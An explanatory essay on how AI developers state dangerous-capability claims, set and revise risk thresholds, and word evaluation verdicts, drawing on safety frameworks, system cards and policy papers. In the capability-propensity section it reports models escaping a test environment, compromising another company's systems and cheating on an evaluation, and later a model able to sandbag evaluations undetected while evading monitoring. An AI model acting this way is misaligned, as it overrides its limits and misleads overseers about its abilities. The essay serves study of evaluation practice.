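# Dangerous-capability and risk-threshold claims about AI models: how they are stated and what they assume

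## The parts of a dangerous-capability claim

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. Such an ability is called a dangerous capability, whether the model would act alone or assist a person. After the tests, the company publishes a conclusion, often in a single sentence, that the model has the capability, lacks it, or has crossed a threshold the company set in advance. This conclusion affects decisions such as who gets to use the model and how closely its developer has to guard it. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run similar tests and publish their own findings.

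### Tests and documents

A capability evaluation is a test or study meant to show what a model can do. Some are sets of exam questions. Others test how far the model can get in a simulated network, or compare people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who attempt it without. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual process. Evaluators begin with a threat model, an account of who would cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. They can't safely test some harms directly, such as the release of a pathogen, so they design proxy tasks, which are safe or simpler stand-ins for the dangerous work. They then try to get the model's best performance using prompts, tools, extra training or computing time, a step called elicitation. If the model succeeds at the proxy tasks, the developer has to act, for instance by holding back the release.

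The developer's safety framework specifies what the developer has to do. This is a published policy that sets capability thresholds (described levels of ability) and commits the company to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, once a model reaches one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a typical example. If a model can give novices meaningful help in creating and deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

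The test results appear in a system card, the report a developer releases with a new model, along with basics such as how the model was trained and what its limits are. A risk report is a newer kind of document, in which a developer periodically argues how much risk its models pose as a group. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one from February 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an outside review of its section on automated research and development. Usually, though, the company that builds a model also tests it, states the conclusion and decides what to do about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

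### A short history

Researchers were testing models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness well before many of them tested for help with weapons. In May 2023 Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed adding tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 21 authors, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation (breaking out of the developer's control and keeping copies running elsewhere). Under their plan, a worrying result could lead a developer to pause a training run, narrow or stop a release, or tighten security. They thought nothing could replace testing by the developer's own staff, who know the model best and have the deepest access to it, but they also wanted testing by outside researchers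 and independent auditors, though they described the auditing field as under-developed. Later in 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert design and synthesise a new biological weapon. They admitted that the threshold for "dangerous enough" was unclear.

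AI companies began setting these thresholds in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names the early detailed ones as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks, and METR's December 2025 update lists twelve companies that have one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced during 2025 that a new model had triggered an early-warning alert, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. The same report says that if a model reaches Critical, the top level in OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development until its safeguards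 and security controls meet a set standard. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include many Chinese companies and institutes, also recommends dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

### Capability, propensity and risk

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident is evidence of both their capability, because they were able to do this, and their propensity, meaning what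 a model tends to do, because they did it in pursuit of something their operators had not intended. A model can have either without the other. One that obediently helps a criminal has a dangerous capability but no bad propensity of its own, and one that ignores its instructions may be too weak to do much harm.

A capability evaluation tests only what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. This rule is cautious, and it spares evaluators from having to predict intentions. But because it assumes misuse or misbehavior, a statement about capability is not yet a statement about risk, which is the chance and size of harm.

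Suppose that five groups a year try to make a certain pathogen, that each has a 1 percent chance of success, and that a model raises this to 2 percent. The expected rate of success rises from once in twenty years to once in ten. If only one group tried per decade, the same increase would add one expected success per thousand years. Testing the model cannot show which case applies, because the cases differ only in how many groups try. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone is prepared to accept. It differs from a capability threshold because knowing whether a model has crossed it requires knowing about attackers, safeguards and the outside world's defences, as well as the model.

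### Six parts of a complete claim

A system card might contain a sentence like this invented example: "The model does not give novices significant help with a biological weapon." A reader would need to know six things to check this claim, and the sentence gives little information about any of them, even though it sounds definite.

| Part | In the invented sentence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | "the model" | Which version, with which tools, before or after its training to refuse |
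| Actor | "novices" | Their schooling, money, numbers and patience |
| Task | "a biological weapon" | Which agent, and which stages from first plan to release |
| Conditions | nothing | Time allowed, number of attempts, skill at prompting, access to a laboratory |
| Comparison | nothing | Help compared with a search engine, a textbook or last year's model |
| Verdict | "does not give significant help" | How much help is significant, and how sure the evaluators are |

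Configuration matters because "the model" can refer to several different systems. Developers train the public version to refuse certain requests and may put filters around it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators who want to know what a malicious user could get may need a version without the safety training, and permission to train it further, even though the public has only monitored access. Evaluators could publish results from either the filtered product or the unfiltered model underneath and call both "the model."

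CSIS usefully compares an actor's expertise, money, materials and contacts to the rungs of a ladder leading up to a gate, with a harmful outcome behind it. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI adds more. Whether the added rungs are the missing ones depends on the actor. Advice on an experiment may be useless to someone with no laboratory but may be just what a well-equipped group needs. So a claim about novices does not carry over to other actors, and even "novice" could cover both a school-leaver and a chemist who has never worked with viruses.

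Two findings that CSIS reports side by side show how much a result can depend on the task. In one study, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, which is odds of one to nine, about one in three of the model group would have.) In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Someone could cite the first to argue that AI helps with dangerous biology and the second to argue that it does not, but the first tested writing and the second tested bench work. The 4.7 figure also depends on the comparison group, and the advantage could have been much smaller against people with a slightly older model.

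Test conditions can determine the result, but they get the least attention, probably because they look like routine details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on red-teaming, where testers play the attacker, in which the instructions to the testers, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools all considerably affected what the testers found.

With all six parts in place, the invented claim might read as follows. Two hundred adults with no biology beyond secondary school spent two days writing plans for making a named pathogen. Half of them used version 3.1 of the model, with its refusals switched off and web search on, and half had web search only. Expert graders judged about one plan in ten workable in each group, and the results rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a gain of more than ten percentage points. This version is clumsy, but it shows how much the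 word "significant" left open. With a hundred people in each group, a gain of eight points remains possible, which would nearly double the success rate, and statistics can't settle whether eight points is a lot of help with a biological weapon.

### Toulmin's terms

The long version is about written plans and the short one is about a weapon. Going from the first to the second requires a step in reasoning, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin supplied the standard vocabulary for such steps in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He drew on the practice of law courts, where someone who makes an assertion, or claim, must support it if challenged. The objector first asks "What have you got to go on?", and the answer is the evidence, which Toulmin called the data. An objector who accepts every fact may still ask "How do you get there?" More facts won't help, since the same question would apply to them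 too. The speaker must then give a general rule that licenses the step from facts of this type to a conclusion of that type, which Toulmin called the warrant.

In Toulmin's own example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the evidence is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the warrant holds only generally, the claim needs a qualifier, such as "presumably", to show how strongly the evidence supports it. A rebuttal is a circumstance that would defeat the claim even though the evidence is true, such as Harry's parents both being foreigners or Harry having since become an American. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) also describes the remaining element, the backing, which is the reason for trusting the warrant. In Harry's case, the backing is the nationality statutes.

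The invented sentence can be divided into the same parts. The claim is that the model does not give novices significant help with a biological weapon, and the evidence is the trial of two hundred adults. The warrant would have to be something like "If a model does not help novices write better plans, we can assume it would not help them make the weapon." The sentence leaves out this rule, which the trial did not test. The rule is an unstated premise, a statement that the reader has to supply and that must be true for the evidence to support the claim. The sentence also has no qualifier. One possible rebuttal is that two days were too short for beginners to learn how to prompt the model well. Another is that the model held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For each rebuttal, the claim also relies on the unstated premise that this did not happen.

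Toulmin remarked that people appeal to their data openly and to their warrants only implicitly, and this is also true of evaluation reports. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators usually assume, without stating it, that if they cannot get a model to perform well on the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. They say this inference requires evaluators to have thought of all the relevant routes to harm and to have elicited what the model can really do. It also requires that anyone who could do the dangerous task could do the proxy task, since otherwise a model might fail the proxy and still do the dangerous task another way. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these premises for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for an AI system acting on its own, which may find routes that no human considered. They want regulators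 to make developers list and defend such premises, and if the defence fails, they would allow no conclusion beyond the specific tests.

Toulmin noted that a person who rejects every warrant leading from the past and present to the future makes rational prediction impossible. Similarly, a regulator who accepted no unproven premise would never accept a safety claim about anything. The Bermuda warrant can safely go unstated because anyone who doubts it can look up the law. The warrant about written plans has no comparable backing. The two virology findings neither support nor refute it, since they suggest that a model can help on paper without measurably helping in the lab. The warrant fails in the opposite case, where a model adds nothing to a novice's plan but can work out what to change after an experiment goes wrong. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that frontier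 models already did better than experts on certain troubleshooting tasks in biology and chemistry.

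## How thresholds are defined and revised

Developers and lawmakers set thresholds to define in advance when a model becomes too dangerous. So far they have used four quantities: the computing power used to train the model, what the model can do, how much risk it adds, and how large a harm must be to count. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure but the least closely related to danger.

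### What a threshold measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. They still find it useful as a first filter because a developer can forecast it before training starts, but they would not use it to decide whether a release is safe.

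The filter also becomes less accurate over time. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning could already unlock new capabilities with less training than before. In a June proposal for regulating AI developers, Anthropic (2026) kept the 10²⁵ threshold but added a size test of more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. It also suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, since dangerous models may come to need less training.

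Capability thresholds are closer to harm, and developers can test for them, so most safety frameworks rely on them. Unlike risk thresholds, however, they don't account for attackers and defences. Koessler and colleagues give examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such levels, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2024, AI companies did not appear to have comparable limits.

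Laws and policies also define how large a harm has to be, but this is only half of a risk threshold because it leaves the probability open. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Its only indication of probability is the word "material". When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, it set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor then agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets no casualty figure. Companies that sign it define their own tiers of systemic risk and say which ones they would accept.

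OpenAI's own framework sets a much higher bar, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people could be a catastrophe under Californian law but fall short of this definition, so a model that poses no risk of severe harm by OpenAI's standard could still pose a risk of catastrophe by California's. The company says that its other safety work covers smaller harms, and in May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

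### From an acceptable risk to a capability line

In a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler and colleagues want developers to work backwards from risk to capability. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a threat model to set the capability threshold at the level where risk would exceed that limit unless safeguards reduced it. The developer could then test for that capability instead of estimating risk again for every release.

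An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack, and analysts estimate that 20 groups a year make a serious attempt. Let n be the number of attempts, p₀ each group's chance of success without the model, and p₁ its chance with the model. As long as these chances are small,

added yearly chance ≈ n × (p₁ − p₀).

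With 20 attempts, each group's chance may rise by 1/10,000 divided by 20, or 5 in a million. With 2 attempts, it may rise by 50 in a million, ten times as much.

No experiment could directly detect a rise of 5 in a million, since that is one extra success in 200,000 attempts. The company has to split an attempt into stages and test one of them. For example, a group without the model might have a 1 in 10 chance of writing a workable plan and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying it out, or 1 in 100,000 overall. If the model improves only the plans, the company can calculate how much improvement it may allow.

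| Serious attempts a year | Permitted rise in each attempt's chance | Permitted share of groups with a workable plan (10% without the model) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 in 1,000,000 | 15% |
| 2 | 5 in 100,000 | 60% |

The capability threshold is a gain of 50 percentage points if there are 2 attempts a year and 5 points if there are 20. The difference comes entirely from the number of attempts, which can't be determined by testing the model. The imagined trial in the previous section ruled out a gain of more than 10 points. That would put the model below the threshold if there are 2 attempts a year, but leave the question open if there are 20.

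The model might also change the number of attempts. If its reputation drew in another 20 groups, each with the old 1 in 100,000 chance, the yearly chance would rise by 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit, even though the model would not have improved anyone's chances. Koessler and colleagues point out that the information needed for such estimates is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and with what means.

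The limit of 1 in 10,000 also needs a basis. Regulators have based their limits on the risks people accept in daily life, copied other industries, or occasionally weighed costs against benefits, and the resulting limits differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British authority treats 1 in 10,000, the limit in the example, as unacceptable, while a Swiss authority treats 1 in a billion as unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. With the Swiss limit and 20 attempts, each attempt's chance could rise by only 5 in 100 billion.

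It also matters which dangers, companies and time period a limit covers. The US once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), each set at 30 in a million, and later replaced them with one combined limit about equal to their sum. An AI company that allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 for biology and the same again for cyberattacks accepts twice the risk of either limit. If ten companies each allowed 1 in 10,000 for biology alone, the total could reach 1 in 1,000 a year with every company inside its own limit. A limit on harm within 12 months of release fits a business calendar, but it would leave out later harm from a group that might need several years to make a weapon.

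Koessler and colleagues make a good case for using risk thresholds anyway. Stating risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, lets a company check whether it is stricter about biology than about cyberattacks. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder to see an estimate and then decide that this much risk is acceptable. A developer that asks only whether a capability *could* lead to disaster, as Koessler and colleagues think most did in 2024, may set its thresholds too strictly, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may improve its defences.

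The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and some routes to harm have not occurred to anyone. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes a biased estimate hard to detect. Having different experts estimate separate stages of a route to harm would help, because no single expert would control the final figure, and regulators could make their own estimates. Koessler and colleagues partly accept the objection. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and capability thresholds to remain the main trigger for action. The problem is hard to avoid by omitting a risk threshold, because a company that sets its capability threshold at a 15 percent success rate has still accepted some level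 of risk, whether or not it has worked out what that level is.

### The wording of current thresholds

OpenAI's framework has two levels in each of three areas. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a danger with no ready precedent, and requires safeguards even during development. The table paraphrases the April 2025 version.

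| Area and level | What the model can do | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | How much assistance is meaningful |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved | How dangerous and how novel the threat must be |
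| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Which defences make a target reasonably hardened |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | How many systems, how hardened, and what counts as novel |
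| AI self-improvement, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | How to measure the effect on researchers |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | What counts as superhuman, or as a generation |

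Parts of this are fairly exact. The biology threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021, so earlier AI models can't raise the baseline, and it defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. That answers one question the invented sentence in the previous section left open. The word "meaningful" is much less exact. In the worked example, a reasonable person could apply it to the gain of 5 percentage points or only to the gain of 50.

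One half of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold requires a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, in a fifth of the time it used to take. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the company could confirm that a model had met it only after progress had continued at that speed for several months. The halt that OpenAI requires at the Critical level would therefore come months after the acceleration began. The other half of the definition, a superhuman research scientist, is meant as the earlier sign but has no numerical criterion.

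OpenAI applied the Critical cybersecurity wording to a model called Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes benchmarks of Astra's skill at exploiting flaws, and expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in which it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. The post does not give a number for "many" or explain how the browser and operating system were hardened. It also paraphrases "without human intervention" as without a person guiding each step, which is looser because someone who picks the target, sets up the tools and restarts the model after a failure has intervened without guiding each step.

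Reading the threshold loosely was the cautious choice here, because it made the threshold easier to meet and triggered stronger safeguards. A less cautious developer could use the same wording to argue that the threshold had not been met, because a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems or because its engineers had intervened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. It also makes the related objection that OpenAI had not stated how sure the company has to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

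Anthropic has a threshold for the automation of AI research and two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background, and CB-2 covers novel weapons. For most of 2026, both weapons thresholds depended on whether a model could "significantly" help. This wording has the same problem as OpenAI's "meaningful", because it gives no way to rank saving an expert team six months against correcting a single error that would have ruined the team's work.

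Google DeepMind includes harm in its definition of a threshold. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. So although the company calls this a capability level, applying it requires some estimate of how many such actors exist and what they would do, which means the definition depends on the term n from the worked example.

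The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, defines two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marks an intolerable level, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. The yellow line leaves a margin for tests that underestimate the model, but only if the lines are far enough apart that a single new model cannot jump from below yellow to above red. Otherwise, the warning comes too late to be useful.

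### How developers have rewritten their thresholds

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company said in August 2026 that this was well before any model approached the abilities the framework described. In that version, OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it replaced the scale with the High and Critical levels, and it may release a High model if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories and the new attention to threats such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others were concerned about the changes.

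The same revision removed persuasion, which had its own thresholds in the first version. At the old Critical level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions, including that the harm is severe, was not achievable with existing tools such as those of 2021, and is immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not meet these conditions and moved it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning with its products. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society has to respond to many kinds of AI persuasion, but thought OpenAI was still responsible for doing its part. A model's reaching the old Critical level of persuasion would no longer trigger any action under the framework.

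In February 2026, Anthropic issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which changed what reaching a capability threshold requires of the company. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to safeguards that would bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable absolute level. The new policy has a table matching capability thresholds to the safeguards that the whole industry ought to have, and lists Anthropic's own plans separately. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what several developers do and one company's safeguards can't keep it low. The example above, in which ten companies each stay within their own limit, illustrates the same problem. But the argument supports industry-wide rules more clearly than it supports a weaker promise by one company, since each company still controls its own contribution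 to the total.

Anthropic changed the wording of two thresholds, on novel weapons and automated AI research, in the Risk Report it published on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons test went from whether a model can "significantly help" to whether it can "functionally substitute" for human experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the new wording on automated AI research was harder to parse but acceptable. He objected to the new weapons wording because it covers only the replacement of scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways a model could help, though he granted that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario.

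Two hypothetical groups illustrate the change. The first has good engineers but no virologist, and a model that gives it advice as good as a virologist's meets both wordings. The second already has three virologists, and a model cuts their work from four years to one. This is significant help by any ordinary standard, but the group did not lack expertise and the model has not substituted for anyone, so on a strict reading the model may stay below the new threshold. Substitution is probably easier to test than whether a model helps "significantly", since evaluators can give a model and a human expert the same task and compare the results. The new wording may therefore be clearer but narrower, and defining one route to harm better doesn't make up for leaving out others.

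A few days later, on 18 August, OpenAI said it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds and most of the text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It appears not to have published a new version by the end of November. When it designated Astra as Critical in September, it used the 2025 wording, which did not specify a safeguards standard for Critical models. The same post said these safeguards must cover criminals using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI was therefore defining the standard after it had built the first model that needed it.

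Later posts were mostly about procedure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, said the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model may move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. These reviews could catch dangers that no threshold covers, but they don't specify how many systems count as "many".

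On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a different type of threshold in *People must remain in control of the future*. All leading developers would share a series of capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

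Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each piece that comes next. If the passage has N pieces and the model gave them probabilities q₁ to q_N, then

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave two pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as choosing evenly among four options each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

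Perplexity is an exact number, whereas the cybersecurity thresholds use words such as "many" and "hardened", but it has much the same drawbacks as training compute. A perplexity score doesn't specify an attacker, target or harm, so someone still has to show which scores correspond to which dangers. The score also depends on the passage and on how the developer splits it into tokens. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which Pachocki conceded that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code. For safeguards, OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor what their models do, and it admits that interpreting any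 such standard will take some judgement.

### Whether to move a line as models approach it

There are good reasons to revise a threshold, since it may turn out to describe something harmless or to miss a danger that nobody had thought of. OpenAI was describing models that did not yet exist in 2023, so it probably got some clauses wrong. Mowshowitz argues that a company that could never loosen its rules would have to avoid strict ones from the start. Koessler and colleagues make a similar argument for risk thresholds, which let developers change their safeguards as they learn more while the limit on harm stays fixed.

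Companies learn most about a threshold when a model is close to it, which is also when they have the most to gain from changing it. Koessler and colleagues warn of motivated reasoning once the results are in. Standard risk management guards against this by fixing the order of the work. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any particular risk. A company that edits a threshold when a model is nearly finished reverses this order, even if the edit is an improvement.

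Mowshowitz says he takes the companies' thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect its developer to change the threshold or work around it. If a model stayed below the threshold but obviously posed the danger it was meant to capture, he would expect the developer to act as if the model had crossed it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release and when. He still wants companies to honour a threshold they believe shouldn't count, even when that requires a real sacrifice, because the original idea was that a company would say what it would do and then do it. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and the practice of loosening thresholds could presumably spread in the same way.

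Outsiders could judge a revision more easily if the developer had derived the threshold from a stated risk. Suppose the company in the worked example moves its line from 15 percent of groups with a workable plan to 60 percent. It might have learned that there are 2 serious attempts a year rather than 20. Or it might still expect 20 attempts but now accept ten times the risk, 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000. Either change would lead to the same new threshold. If the company publishes its estimate of attempts and its risk limit, a reader can see which of the two it changed and ask for the evidence. If it publishes only the 60 percent figure, or only replaces one adverb with another, the reader has to take the company's word that the revision reflects new information.

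## How verdicts are worded, from "reached" to "cannot rule out"

After testing a model against a threshold, a developer has to announce a verdict. Developers use several verdicts besides "reached" and "not reached", because their tests often don't settle whether the model has reached the threshold, and they have to decide on safeguards anyway.

How a developer resolves an uncertain case depends on the burden of proof, which determines who has to produce evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so the court acquits a defendant whose guilt remains in doubt. Similarly, a developer that requires proof of danger before adding safeguards will release a doubtful model without them, while one that requires proof of safety before omitting safeguards will add them to the same model.

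### The verdicts in use

| Verdict | What would make it true | What would refute it | Who has the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | Success at what the threshold describes, under the conditions it sets | Signs that the success came from leaked answers, human help or easier targets | Whoever says the model is dangerous |
| Not reached | Good reason to think nobody covered by the threat model could get the ability out of the model | One genuine success by anyone | The developer, if it wants to do without the safeguards |
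| Cannot rule out | Evidence that leaves a real chance that the model is over the threshold | A test good enough to exclude that chance | Nobody has to prove the ability, and the developer has to disprove it |
| Treated as reached | The developer's decision to apply the safeguards | Only a failure to apply them | The developer, for the safeguards alone |
| Approaching, or on the cusp | A small gap and steady progress towards closing it | Later models that fail to cross by a stated date | Whoever makes the forecast |
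| Risk is "low" or "very low" | Probability and harm that together fall below some level | A sound estimate above that level | The developer |

A demonstration can prove that a model has reached a threshold. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards, and Anthropic judged in their *System Card* (2026) that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", which concern known chemical and biological weapons. The company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

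"Not reached" is harder to establish because it covers everything users might get the model to do, including what no evaluator tried. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that OpenAI's framework treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound, since people may later find better tools and techniques. The verdict also depends on the passing score the developer chooses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, one of several stand-ins for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI had set the passing score at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called this choice difficult and preliminary, and expects to change its methods and thresholds.

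A low score is also weaker evidence of low capability if the model can hide what it knows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A lack of visible sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence of full effort than it would be for a model whose sandbagging was always detectable. This doesn't show that Astra held back on the biology tests, where nobody reports having asked it to.

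When a result falls close to a threshold, the verdict may include a qualifier. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, persuasion by voice was low risk and persuasion by text "marginally" crossed into medium risk. OpenAI's scorecard rated persuasion Medium overall. Samadi suggests that the label may spread more easily than the qualification, so a reader who hears only "Medium" would not learn that one result was low and the other barely medium.

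A company that calls a model "on the cusp" of a threshold is making a forecast. In June 2025 OpenAI described its preparations as its models approached the High threshold in biology, and the next month it treated one of them as High. That forecast was useful because it gave OpenAI a reason to prepare. But unless a company states a date and a distance from the threshold, nobody can show that its forecast was wrong, because a model that hasn't crossed the threshold could still be about to cross it.

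Anthropic has also used the verdict "inconclusive". In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not count this as crossing the threshold because the test appeared saturated (models score so high that it no longer separates them) and used simulated people as targets. These are fair reasons to distrust the score, but the same evidence could have supported "cannot rule out", and readers would be more likely to expect precautions after that verdict than after "inconclusive".

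### What "cannot rule out" means

"Cannot rule out" is a statement about the evidence. If two companies test identical models, the one with the better test may be able to rule out a capability that the other cannot.

Suppose that evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance that a model is above a threshold before they test it, and that they will rule this out only if the chance falls below 5 percent. To keep the example simple, suppose that a model below the threshold always fails the test. If a model above the threshold would pass with probability s, then after a failed test

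chance that the model is above the threshold = 0.30 × (1 − s) / [0.30 × (1 − s) + 0.70].

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being above the threshold before testing. If it fails a strong test, which catches 95 percent of models above the threshold, that chance falls to about 2 percent, and the evaluators can rule out the capability. If it fails a weak test, which catches only half of them, the chance falls only to about 18 percent, and the evaluators cannot rule it out. A company that ran no tests could also truthfully say that it cannot rule out the capability, though the chance would still be 30 percent.

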